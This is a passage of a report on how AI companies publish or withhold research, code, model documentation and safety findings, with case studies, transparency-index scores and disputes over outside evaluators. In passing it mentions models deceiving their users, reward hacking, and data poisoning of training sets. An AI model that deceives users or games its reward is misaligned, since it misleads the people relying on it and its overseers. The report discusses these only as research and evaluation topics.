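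Days after the protest, DeepMind promised to release the code within six months, and it did so in November 2024. Anyone could download the code for noncommercial use, but academics had to apply for the weights. The protest probably had an effect, partly because the scientists could cite a written rule that Nature had set aside. They would have had no rule to cite if DeepMind had instead published a technical report on its own website.

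By November, the Chinese companies Baidu and ByteDance and the American start-up Chai Discovery had presented their own versions of AlphaFold 3, based on the published description. Withholding the code had hardly stopped companies with strong engineering teams, some of them potential competitors. It mostly affected university groups that wanted to test or adapt the model but lacked the resources to rebuild it.

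### Google DeepMind's embargo

On 1 April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had tightened its publication rules. According to *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), some papers now faced a six-month embargo, and researchers needed several approvals before they could publish. The embargo applied to work on generative AI (systems that produce text, images and the like) that the company considered strategically sensitive. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* describes a looser practice, in which managers sometimes held papers for up to six months and refused permission to publish others. Researchers can plan their careers around a fixed delay, but they may never get credit for work that managers can hold back at their discretion.

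Researchers also said that DeepMind had held back work showing that Google's own models performed worse than others. According to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, it also held back work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. Managers may have withheld the OpenAI work to avoid a public quarrel, or to give OpenAI time to fix a flaw. It can't have been to protect the reputation of Gemini, Google's main family of models.

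If the accounts are accurate, the rules also restrict some safety research. Bostrom argued that safety work should be published because outsiders can correct a developer's optimism about its own system. They need unflattering results like these to do so. A rule against helping competitors would not need to cover such results, since a rival learns little about training from a list of Gemini's faults.

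In response to the report, DeepMind said that it remained committed to publishing research and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to the wider field. This statement is vague and consistent with everything the researchers described.

The Financial Times spoke to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Their agreement is good evidence that DeepMind's publication rules became stricter. It can't establish how many papers DeepMind delayed or whether the typical researcher noticed, because DeepMind has thousands of staff and those with a blocked paper have the most reason to talk to a journalist. The sources are anonymous, so readers can't judge their motives. Many outlets repeated the story, but they relied on the same interviews, so their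 reports aren't additional evidence.

Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* quotes one current researcher who told the newspaper, "I cannot imagine us putting out the Transformer paper for general use now". This is one person's guess about a hypothetical decision. A six-month embargo alone would have moved the Transformer paper from June to December 2017 and delayed OpenAI's first GPT model, published in June 2018, by at most half a year. An outright refusal to publish could have had a much larger effect, though other groups were working on similar ideas.

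### Did researchers leave because of the rules?

Zeki Data, a British firm that tracks technical staff, has suggested that the stricter publication rules made DeepMind less attractive to researchers. Nolan (2026) reports the firm's figures in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*. DeepMind gained about 12 researchers and advanced engineers for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, and about two in the third quarter of 2026. For 2025 the ratio was 3 at Meta, 5.7 at OpenAI and 22 at Anthropic. DeepMind made 49% of such hires in Europe, the Middle East and Africa in 2022–23, but only 18.6% in 2025–26.

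The ratio of hires to departures can fall even if no more people leave. A laboratory that hires 600 people a year and loses 50 has a ratio of 12. If it later hires only 100 and still loses 50, its ratio is 2. Fast-growing companies get high ratios almost automatically. Anthropic's research and engineering staff has grown by about 152% a year since 2022, compared with 27% at DeepMind. DeepMind's starting ratio of 12 may also be too high, because Google merged its Brain research team into DeepMind in April 2023 and Zeki may have counted some of the transferred staff as arrivals.

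Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, said only that the decline coincided with the tighter rules. With one figure for 2023 and one for 2026, readers can't tell whether the ratio dropped before or after the rules changed. Three current and two former employees gave Nolan other explanations: large cash offers from rivals such as Meta and Microsoft, frustration about Google's position in the AI race, low morale, and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before those companies go public. A former engineer said that people who had joined a research laboratory "were asked to build products for Google".

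Where people went after leaving DeepMind is also evidence against publication rules being the main reason they left. Of those who left in the twelve months before the analysis, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Anthropic and OpenAI reveal very little about how they train their models, so someone who left mainly because they couldn't publish would be unlikely to choose either. Pay and shares are a more likely explanation for those moves. The rules may have mattered more to the other 40%, who include the founders of several start-ups.

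Zeki also found what Nolan calls a net loss of expertise in language models and multimodal systems, which handle images or sound as well as text. These specialists made up 19.2% of leavers and 15.6% of joiners. But if DeepMind gained two people for each one it lost over the whole period, it gained about 31 of these specialists for every 19 it lost. Their number therefore probably rose, though their share of the staff may have fallen.

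These data are better than anecdotes because they cover 20,900 people at ten companies. Zeki compiled them from public information in August 2026, so they can miss people who don't post their jobs online. Even a complete count of moves wouldn't show why people moved. To test the explanation, someone could compare DeepMind teams whose papers fell under the embargo with teams whose papers didn't, before and after the change.

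### DeepSeek's R1 and the Chinese case for publishing

In January 2025, DeepSeek posted a preprint on how it trained R1, a model that learned to reason by being rewarded for correct final answers. It also released the weights under a license that lets anyone use, change and sell the model. It did not release the full training data or training code. Nature published the paper in September 2025 after eight experts reviewed it. R1 was probably the first major language model to go through peer review at a journal.

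In response to the review, DeepSeek toned down descriptions in the paper that made the model sound human and added details about the training data and safety. It also disclosed that the reasoning training had cost about $294,000, on top of roughly $6 million for the base model. Some people suspected that R1 had learned from the outputs of OpenAI's models. DeepSeek told the reviewers that it hadn't copied OpenAI's reasoning examples, but that the web pages used to train its base model contained some AI-written text. The reviewers couldn't confirm this without the full data.

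Nature published the reviewers' reports with the R1 paper, so anyone can see what the reviewers objected to and what DeepSeek changed. Outsiders have no such record of DeepMind's internal reviews. Peer review improved the paper's account of R1 but didn't affect DeepSeek's decision to release the model. The paper appeared eight months after the release, when people had already downloaded R1 millions of times.

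In a 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet 36Kr, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, explained why the company publishes its methods. He thought that keeping a method secret gives only a temporary lead, and that DeepSeek's lasting advantage was its staff and what they had learned. He also thought that the company lost little by publishing, and that engineers are proud when others build on their work. American companies offered academics a similar bargain in the 2010s. Alibaba, which is in the position of the mining company in Bostrom's example, has a different reason. It sells cloud computing and earns money when developers run its free models on its servers.

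Chinese companies probably also have a commercial reason to release weights, though executives mention it less often. A foreign customer who doesn't trust a Chinese company's servers can run an open-weight model on their own. Chinese models have gained users abroad through lower prices and better performance, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Free weights make them cheaper still. These motives could change once a company leads the field and has more to lose, and we can't tell from R1 what DeepSeek would do in that position.

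### Stated policies at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta

Anthropic has the most explicit policy on capabilities research. In a 2023 statement of its views on AI safety, it wrote that it generally doesn't publish this work because it doesn't want to speed up progress in AI capabilities. It also promised to be careful about demonstrating frontier capabilities, even without publishing the methods. It does publish a lot of safety research, including work on how models represent information internally. This policy is close to the rule of publishing safety research and withholding capabilities research, and is similarly hard to apply to research that is both.

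OpenAI's 2018 Charter, a set of principles, committed the company to publishing most of its AI research at that time. It also predicted that safety and security concerns would lead OpenAI to publish less in the future, and that sharing research on safety, policy and standards would become more important. OpenAI did publish less, but the prediction did not mention competition, which the company listed first among its reasons for withholding the details of GPT-4. In August 2025 OpenAI moved slightly back toward openness by releasing the weights of two models called gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2.

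Meta's position has shifted the most. In July 2024, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg called open source the path forward for AI and argued that giving models away didn't undercut Meta's revenue, because the company doesn't make its money by selling access to them. A year later, in a letter about superintelligence, he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open-source, citing new safety concerns. Both texts are mainly about releasing models, and neither specifies how much Meta's researchers may publish about methods.

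None of these statements includes a test that a paper must pass, a maximum delay or an appeal process, so outsiders can't tell whether a company has broken its own policy. A researcher considering a job at one of these companies would learn more by asking which recent papers the team had tried to publish.

### OpenAI's mathematics: public proofs from a private model

In late 2026 OpenAI published a very large number of results and withheld the model that produced them. It had tried this on a small scale in August, when an internal version of its next model, Astra, solved or advanced a set of long-standing problems. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that the tokens used to find the solutions would cost roughly $2,000 at the price of an existing model. People prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model then wrote each argument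 in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, and Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) covered the mathematics as part of the launch news.

By then, OpenAI had begun training another model. On 21 September, the company announced in a post titled *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that this model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and more than 100 other open problems. The pace had surprised OpenAI's mathematicians, who were discussing how to inform the field.

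OpenAI asked several leading mathematicians to form an advisory board. They instead set up an independent body, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, whose members include Timothy Gowers, Martin Hairer and Edward Witten. The members take no payment, publish their recommendations and will advise any AI company, but they can't make a company follow the advice.

On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. OpenAI said in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it had drawn on the group's advice. It also released Lean versions of many proofs, summaries of the model's reasoning for ten results, and estimates of the computing used. An average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive service for individuals. OpenAI said it was working to release the model responsibly, but gave no date.

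The company also disclosed that it had tried about 4,000 problems, so the model made progress on roughly 9% of them. Readers could not have calculated that rate from the successes alone. Few academic papers mention the problems their authors failed to solve.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after releasing 722. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that two others depended on. OpenAI gave the reason in a public log of changes, faster and more clearly than many journals do. But when a company posts hundreds of papers at once, outside mathematicians have to find many of the remaining errors in proofs that don't yet have a Lean version.

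Withholding the model matters less here than in most AI research, because a reader can check a proof and use the theorem in further work without knowing how anyone found the proof. The same isn't true of a safety test on a closed model. But mathematicians also want to learn how to find such proofs, and they can't learn much from ten summaries for 372 problems.

Besides good presentation, the advisory group had asked AI companies to "stop testing advanced mathematical problems on proprietary models", as quoted in TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). More than two dozen winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics, had signed an open letter warning that the rush to solve problems threatened the purpose of mathematical research. The group could only advise, and OpenAI followed its advice on how to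 publish but refused to stop the tests, arguing that it needs them to develop better tools for science.

### Cryptographic weaknesses: news without the method

Two months later OpenAI and Anthropic published much less. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They had told the US government first and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when.

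They wanted to give defenders time. The remedy is to switch to newer standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers and use different mathematics that doesn't share the weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI brought their own switch forward from several years away to the first half of 2027. They judged that the public faced no immediate threat.

In July Anthropic had published similar research without waiting. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and a new way to attack a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected any system in use, so waiting would have protected nobody. Both pieces of work show off its models' abilities about equally well, so Anthropic seems to have based its decisions on who could be harmed.

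This is one of the better cases for withholding, because a defense exists, defenders need time to install it, and the companies told them before telling the public. This resembles the usual practice in computer security, but the repair is far slower because every bank, government and website has to replace part of its cryptography. Many will take much longer to do this than Anthropic and OpenAI, so the methods might have to stay secret for years.

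The weaknesses may not stay secret that long. Two companies found weaknesses independently within a few months, which suggests that a third with a similar model could do the same, and according to the statement, American laboratories aren't the only ones that could. The announcement also helps a capable attacker a little, because it confirms that weaknesses exist and that the newer standards are the wrong place to look for them. But the companies could hardly have persuaded thousands of organizations to hurry without telling them why.

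Outsiders can't check much of this. The companies withheld the dates of discovery, so nobody else can work out how long they and the government waited before warning the public. It is also unclear how many organizations they warned privately. The companies had little commercial reason to hide the attacks, which makes their explanation more believable than most. They benefit if people believe their unreleased models are extraordinarily capable, but publishing the attacks would have been an easier way to create that impression.

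### China's draft export controls

Governments can also set publication rules. On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI (Ministry of Commerce, 2026, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号*). The AI list covers large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. The public could comment until 15 November. Until the final list takes effect, exporters must register before they transfer a listed technology abroad or license it to foreign users.

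The draft treats published and unpublished technology very differently:

| What a Chinese developer does | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Uses technology already public through open-source release or academic papers | outside the controls |
| Releases a listed AI technology as open source | automatic license |
| Offers a model to foreigners through an app, website or programming interface | outside the controls |
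| Transfers or licenses a listed technology abroad | registration now; later a license, or a ban for some technologies |

In *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), a spokesperson for China's Ministry of Commerce explained why the ministry wants to revise its list of technologies whose export is banned or restricted. The ministry wants to keep AI under human control, prevent misuse and encourage open-source development. It proposes to ban exports of technology that uses AI to write and alter malicious code, and to restrict exports of technology that uses AI to find software flaws. The spokesperson promised to approve open-source releases almost as soon as a company files the form.

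The exemption is practical, since no government can recall a paper that people have already copied. It also gives companies a reason to publish early, because a technique made public before the final list takes effect is exempt from the controls, while one kept secret may later need a license. Patents and trade secrets normally discourage early publication. The exemption's effect on publishing may be small, because a company that publishes also gives the technique to its domestic competitors.

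Chinese AI companies have less freedom over future open releases than they had over past ones. On 22 October an account linked to Chinese state television reported that DeepSeek and the AI company MiniMax had completed registration for releasing models openly and licensing them abroad, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). Foreigners had been downloading DeepSeek's models for years, so the registration changed little in practice. But the government now learns of such transfers in advance, and it could slow approval without a new law. In July, Reuters reported that officials had talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI about limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models, according to AsiaOne.

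The rules are too new to show any effect on what Chinese researchers publish. An outlet close to the state announced that two well-known companies had registered, but that doesn't show how smaller developers fare. The number of open releases from China over the next year and the time between a model's completion and its release would be better evidence.

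## Disclosure audits: model documentation, code and safety findings

Company statements and press reports show what some developers decided to withhold. Disclosure audits cover developers more evenly, because the auditors look for the same facts from every developer and record what they can't find. The best-known audit is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which a team mainly from Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT has published three times since 2023. A foundation model, such as the one behind a chatbot, is a large model that people can adapt to many uses.

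### How the Index scores a developer

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators, with a point for each fact a developer discloses in enough detail. In this edition, published in December 2025, 34 indicators cover what goes into a model, including data and computing, 30 cover the model and its tests, and 36 cover what happens after release, such as who uses the model and how the developer enforces its rules.

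The team made many indicators stricter for 2025. In earlier editions, a developer could earn a point by saying that its model generates text. It now has to list the abilities it targeted in the later stages of training. A test counts as reproducible only if the developer publishes the code and prompts. Other rules became more lenient. A developer needs to name only its five largest data sources of each kind. If it lacks information, such as how much electricity its cloud provider used, it can get the point by saying so and naming the company that has it.

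The team asked 23 companies to fill in a report on their main model, and seven did. It considered six others too important to leave out, so it gathered their information from public documents with help from an AI agent. The remaining ten, including Microsoft, Apple and Nvidia, got no score. Two researchers independently scored each of the 13 companies on every indicator. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 judgements and settled the rest by discussion. Companies could then correct or add to their answers, which raised the average score by almost ten points.

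### The December 2025 results

| Company | Score | Change from 2024 | Open weights | Wrote its own report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | +31 | yes | yes |
| Writer | 72 | +16 | no | yes |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | down by less than 10 | yes | yes |
| Anthropic | 46 | −5 | no | no |
| Google | 41 | −6 | no | yes |
| Amazon | 39 | −2 | no | yes |
| OpenAI | 35 | −14 | no | yes |
| DeepSeek | 32 | new | yes | no |
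| Meta | 31 | −29 | yes | yes |
| Alibaba | 26 | new | yes | no |
| Mistral | 18 | −37 | no | no |
| Midjourney | 14 | new | no | no |
| xAI | 14 | new | no | no |

The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025. Much of the latest fall comes from the choice of companies, since the four newcomers averaged only 21.5. The nine companies scored in both 2024 and 2025 fell by about six points on average, from roughly 55 to 49. Even that comparison is unreliable, because only nine indicators stayed the same and 55 were new. The team also changed how it collected information. In 2024 every company wrote its own report, and many disclosed facts they had never published before.

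Facts that companies disclosed in 2024 but withheld in 2025 are better evidence of growing secrecy. OpenAI stopped naming its cloud provider. AI21 Labs disclosed the size of its training data and its training compute (6 × 10²³ calculations) for one model, but neither for the next. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025).

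Some of the other losses are less clear. Meta switched from reporting the number of GPUs it used to reporting total GPU-hours (7.38 million), which Wan and colleagues count as a partial step back. But GPU-hours are more useful for estimating training compute, because they already combine the number of chips with the training time. Mistral's main model in 2024 had open weights and its main model in 2025 was closed, so part of its fall reflects a change in what it sells.

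Companies said least about their training data. They earned 15% of the available points for disclosing its basic properties, such as size and languages, 25% for data on how people use the model, 26% for computing and 29% for the model's effects on users and the economy. They earned 69% for their usage policies, which they need anyway for legal reasons. Only IBM and Writer gave the training compute of the final run, and only IBM released its training code. Ten companies disclosed nothing about energy, carbon or water. No company reported how much its training data overlapped with its test questions, so readers can't tell how far a high test score reflects memorized answers.

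Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their data, and that companies see their computing as a competitive advantage. They also point out that IBM earned all 34 points for what went into its model, so full disclosure is possible. But IBM may have risked less by disclosing. It said its Granite 3 8B model cost about $10 million, and it sells to businesses that want to know where a model's data came from. The three highest scorers all sell mainly to businesses. IBM's score therefore doesn't show that a company training a frontier model could disclose as much without taking a greater risk.

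### Why some open-weight developers score poorly

Releasing a model's weights earns one point out of 100. It may help earn a few others, such as those for describing the model's size and design, where DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta each earned three points out of four. But people who download the weights don't learn where the data came from, what risks the developer tested for or how many people use the model. DeepSeek got no points for usage data, effects on society, monitoring after release or safeguards for people who build on its model.

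Some of this is understandable, because a developer can't see what people do with a model on their own computers. Still, it could have earned some of those points by saying it didn't have the information, as IBM and Writer did.

On average, the five open-weight developers scored 50 and the eight closed ones scored 35. IBM accounts for most of that gap. Without it, the open-weight average is 39, which is hardly different from the closed average given so few companies. Releasing a model's weights and documenting it well are therefore separate choices, as Islam and Zaman also found for the documentation of pretraining.

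The December 2025 edition of the index appears to be the latest. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the share of companies agreeing to write a report fell from 74% to 30% in a year, which may make the next edition harder to produce. A smaller check from August 2026, in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), suggests that data is still the main gap. None of the 16 notable open releases it covered came with the account of training data requested by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open source. Mozilla also mentions a Swiss public consortium that released its national model's weights, data and training code, so releasing all three is possible, at least with public money.

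### What a score can't verify

The team checked whether companies answered a question in enough detail, but generally could not check whether the answer was true. For example, nobody outside IBM can confirm the $10 million. A company also gets a point for describing a practice even if the practice is poor, so a company that fully describes a weak safeguard can outscore one that says little about a strong safeguard.

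Meta estimated that training Llama 4 released 1,999 tons of greenhouse gases based on the local electricity supply, and zero tons after counting its purchases of clean energy. Both figures follow accepted accounting methods, so a company could give a formally complete answer with either one, but readers would get a very different impression depending on which they saw.

Scores also depend on how much effort a company puts into the process. Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54, and those that left it to the researchers averaged 25. Part of this gap reflects a real difference in disclosure. On six indicators that depend on inherently public things, such as a change log or downloadable weights, the companies with their own reports averaged 4.6 points and the others averaged 3.5. But searches of public documents also miss information. The AI agent found relevant information that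 the human researchers had missed on about 13 indicators per company, and it missed information they had found on about eight. The team combined both sets of findings, though both searches probably missed some public facts.

All indicators count equally, so publishing a change log adds as much to the total score as revealing the training compute. This makes the total a poor guide to specific questions. Someone trying to reproduce a model needs the scores for data, code and computing, while someone judging its risks needs the scores for testing. Anthropic scored 46 overall, but 0% for computing and 80% for safeguards built into the model.

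### Papers and code as working habits

Houssard (2025), in *Towards Industrial Convergence*, studied how ordinary research teams handle their papers and code, whereas documentation audits cover companies' main products. Houssard took 9,253 papers in four areas of AI (computer vision, language processing, classifiers and expert systems) from Papers with Code, a website that links papers to their code. Houssard then identified the authors' employers, followed each paper from preprint to formal publication, and collected records of the code from GitHub, the website where most programmers share their work.

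| | No company authors | Mixed | Company only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the sample | 79.5% | 15.5% | 5.1% |
| Formally published | 23.2% | 14.3% | 4.7% |
| Average time from preprint to publication | 1.0 years | 1.2 years | 1.3 years |

Houssard concludes that academics need formal publications for their careers, while companies publish selectively and aim for prestigious venues. That is plausible, but the numbers are weaker evidence for it than they appear. If the percentages apply to the whole sample, only about 22 company-only papers were formally published, far too few to estimate an average delay reliably. The difference in delay among the three groups isn't statistically significant by the usual standard, though it is when Houssard combines the two groups with company authors. The 23% formal publication rate for academics also seems very low for a field that publishes mainly at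 conferences. The database may often fail to connect a preprint with its conference version, and if this happens more with company papers, it would exaggerate the gap between companies and academics.

The groups also chose different subjects. Houssard measured variety with Shannon entropy:

*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* log *pᵢ*

Here *pᵢ* is the share of topic *i* among a group's papers. *H* is zero if every paper has the same topic, and it rises as papers spread more evenly over more topics. Large groups cover more topics, so Houssard drew samples of equal size a thousand times and averaged the results. Academic papers were more varied in all four areas, and papers with a company author combined topics in more conventional ways. Liang and colleagues similarly found that academic work was more novel.

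Companies put more work into presenting their code than academics did. Their repositories, the folders that hold a project's files, more often had documentation, images and worked examples. Among popular projects of similar length, those with a company author averaged about 29 main programmers, compared with about 17 for purely academic ones. After release, however, academics maintained their code about as well and answered users' questions somewhat faster. Houssard can't tell whether companies or academics are more likely to share code, because every paper in the sample had code. Besiroglu and colleagues tried to estimate this.

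Mixed teams chose similar topics to companies and took nearly as long to publish, but their publication rate was almost exactly halfway between those of company-only and academic teams. They did best on both citations and GitHub stars, which users give to projects they like. Company-only teams got more stars than academics but fewer citations. The citation result contradicts most citation studies, perhaps because this sample has fewer than 500 company-only papers and excludes research without code.

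Houssard interprets the pattern as academics giving up some of their own habits in exchange for company resources. The data fit that account, but they would look much the same if companies chose academic partners who already worked on commercially useful topics. Following the same academics before and after their first company collaboration would help distinguish the two explanations.

### Who writes the safety papers

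Houssard's sample doesn't separate safety research from other work. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) counted safety papers from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington). The study began with 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. A search of titles and abstracts for words such as "safety", "bias", "evaluation" and "trust" kept about half. An OpenAI language model then classified 1,178 of those as being about safety or reliability.

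This definition includes tests of what models can do, as well as work on privacy, fairness and reliability, so the total is larger than it would be if it counted only research on preventing harm. The language model received only titles and abstracts, and 92 papers had no abstract.

With fractional counting by author, the universities wrote 438 safety papers and the companies wrote 255. Safety papers made up about 17% of the companies' papers, compared with 12% of the universities'. Google DeepMind wrote more safety papers than any university in the sample.

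Company papers also got far more citations. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had more citations for their safety work than any of the six universities. But the totals depend heavily on a few papers. One OpenAI paper on training models to follow instructions, which had about 13,000 citations, seems to be missing from the data. The OpenAI papers that Strauss and colleagues did include had 17,709 citations in total, across all subjects.

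The companies concentrated on testing and on alignment, which means making models behave as people intend. Research on ethics and bias was much more prominent at the universities. Strauss and colleagues took part of their company data from an earlier count by Delaney and colleagues, which covers only technical safety work on models before release. That count would leave out policy research and studies of harm to users, so its totals aren't comparable. Strauss and colleagues still report a broadly similar emphasis.

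The database contains fewer public papers from 2024 than from 2023, with the steepest fall at Google DeepMind. This is consistent with reports of stricter review rules at DeepMind. But the number of papers also fell at Microsoft and at three of the universities, which had no such rules, so delays in adding recent papers to the database may explain part of the decline.

### Thin coverage of harms after release

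To see which practical risks researchers write about, Strauss and colleagues searched all the generative AI papers for words connected with eight subjects:

| Subject | University papers | Company papers | Share classed as safety research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 26% |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 38% |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 18% |
| False statements and coding errors | 28 | 24 | 55% |
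| Influence on users' behavior | 16 | 6 | 38% |
| Advertising, marketing and hiring | 16 | 5 | 28% |
| Audits, standards and model documentation | 15 | 7 | 85% |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 | 94% |

Together these subjects made up about 6% of the university papers and 4% of the company papers. The universities wrote 2.3 times as many papers as the companies overall, but more than six times as many on misinformation. None of the papers on users' behavior covered addiction to chatbots or emotional relationships with them, even though families had already sued a chatbot company over harm to teenagers.

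The exact numbers are not very reliable because the search terms were crude. A paper on finance might be about predicting share prices, not harm, as the last column suggests. "Reward hacking", where a model finds a way to score well without doing the task, is counted under users' behavior although it is largely a training problem. A study of patients that never mentions hospitals or clinicians could be missing. But the counts are so low that better search terms would probably not reverse the conclusion for misinformation or behavior, at least up to March 2025.

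Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives. A company that studies how its chatbot affects lonely teenagers may produce evidence for a lawsuit against itself. Universities don't have that problem, but they lack the conversation records they would need. Companies may also do such research without publishing it, and a count of papers would miss that work. Anthropic has published some, using Clio, a tool that finds patterns in Claude conversations while protecting users' privacy. Strauss and colleagues object that Clio covers people who use Anthropic's own app but not businesses that build Claude into their products.

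They propose giving access in stages. Approved academics would see limited samples of usage records, accredited auditors would see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand what they needed. Companies and researchers who cooperated would get some legal protection. This could reveal harms without anyone publishing the raw records, but the public would depend on what auditors and academics were free to say.

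### Safety research on company websites

Strauss and colleagues found no papers from Anthropic in OpenAlex, the database used in several of the studies described earlier. They had to collect Anthropic's research, and much of OpenAI's, from the companies' websites. Any count that relies on OpenAlex alone could therefore miss much of the two companies' safety research.

Publishing safety research on a website lets a company warn other developers within days about a new way that models fail. The company can also report small or negative results that reviewers might reject as uninteresting, and it can include interactive displays and long lists of examples. Anyone can read the work for free.

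When a company publishes research only on its own website, the main loss is review by an outside expert who can reject it. Reviewers can ask for a missing comparison, question a statistical test or object to an exaggerated conclusion, as Nature's reviewers did with DeepSeek's R1 paper. Readers may raise the same objections online, but the company doesn't have to answer them. The company can also change or remove the page without leaving a public record. If databases don't list the work, later researchers may overlook it or fail to connect it with related studies.

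This research is widely cited despite the lack of peer review. Anthropic's papers in the sample averaged 131 citations, compared with 22 for the universities' papers. Other researchers evidently build on work that no journal or conference has checked, which makes independent checking more important. A company that wants both speed and scrutiny can post a result immediately and submit it to a conference afterwards, as academics usually do.

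### What outside evaluators may publish

Outside evaluators get access to a company's model, so they can check things that readers of its documents can't. In the 2025 Index, only five of the 13 companies named the outside parties they had hired to assess risks. More companies have since promised evaluators access, and in autumn 2026 a dispute arose over what the evaluators could tell the public.

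In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside reviewers should be able to publish their main findings without the company editing them. OpenAI made a similar promise days later. On 13 October Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that until at least 5 October both companies had sought strict control over what reviewers could publish (summarized in Stan, 2026, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*). The companies were especially worried that reviewers working inside their offices might take secrets to a rival. They discussed having their own staff watch the reviewers and banning reviewers from working at two AI companies at once.

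Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said the evaluators it had worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish. It keeps the right to review and approve reports from new firms while they learn how its models work. OpenAI said it doesn't want to approve whole reports. It usually removes secret details, and reviewers may say so when the cuts are large.

These replies leave the companies with considerable control. Anthropic's right of approval applies to new firms, and the first evaluator it had named to work inside the company, in September, was a new firm, Faculty, owned by the consultancy Accenture. Under OpenAI's rule, readers may learn that something is missing but not whether it would have changed the conclusion. Both policies can be consistent with the September promises, depending on who decides what counts as a main finding or a secret.

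The evidence for the dispute comes from two anonymous sources, one of whom said Anthropic's talks with some reviewers seemed to have moved on by 8 October. Reuters also saw a contract stating that the laboratories already using it let review firms publish confidential details without the company's consent. If this is accurate, some developers have accepted much less control than Anthropic and OpenAI wanted. No general settlement seems to have become public by early December.

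### When a safety finding reveals a trade secret

The companies' worry has some basis. To explain why a model deceives its users, for example, an evaluator may have to describe what the company rewarded it for during training, and a rival could learn from that. To show that a model can break into computer networks, the evaluator needs to find the instructions and tools that bring out its best performance. Publishing those would let others check the result, but it would also help attackers and show competitors how to get more out of their own models. In such cases a company can't publish the safety research in full and still hold back the capabilities research.

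Separate facts can also reveal more together than each does alone. Google gave this reason to the Index team for withholding its training compute. The rule of thumb used earlier for DeepSeek's model (compute ≈ 6 × parameters per token × tokens) shows how this works. If a company disclosed a training compute of 10²⁵ calculations and another document gave 49 billion parameters per token, anyone could work out the amount of training text:

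10²⁵ ÷ (6 × 49 billion) ≈ 34 trillion tokens

A competitor would then know roughly how the company had divided its computing between a larger model and more data. This is useful, but the competitor still wouldn't know which text the company chose or how it trained the model afterwards. Google also argued that describing its training data would help people poison it by planting harmful text for the model to learn from.

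Evaluators can report many safety findings, including what a model did, how often and under what conditions, without explaining how the company trained it. Similarly, eight of the 13 companies in the Index, including Google and Anthropic, described in general terms how they protect their model weights from theft, and Wan and colleagues saw little danger in that level of detail.

Secrecy can also protect a company from embarrassment. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models could do, but only four published the results of pre-release risk tests at release. Good test scores attract customers, while a published risk can help someone sue. If a company removes a paragraph from an evaluator's report as a trade secret, outsiders can't tell whether it was protecting a secret or avoiding embarrassment. A regulator or an arbitrator whom neither side can dismiss could read both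 versions and tell them, and could confirm whether the cuts changed the evaluator's conclusion without revealing what the company removed.

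## Performance data: how fast capabilities spread

If secret methods give a company a lasting advantage, other developers' models should stay well behind its own. Researchers can check this without the company's cooperation by giving the same tests to models from many developers. The results show who caught up and when, but they are weaker evidence of how the other developers did it.

### What makes one model better than another

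Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They wanted to know how much of a model's performance comes from computing, how much from methods the whole field shares, and how much from techniques particular to one company. They measured performance with MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects, and corrected the scores for lucky guesses. Then they fitted one equation to all the models:

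ln(*y* ÷ (1 − *y*)) = β₀ + β log₁₀(*c*) + δ + ν + ε

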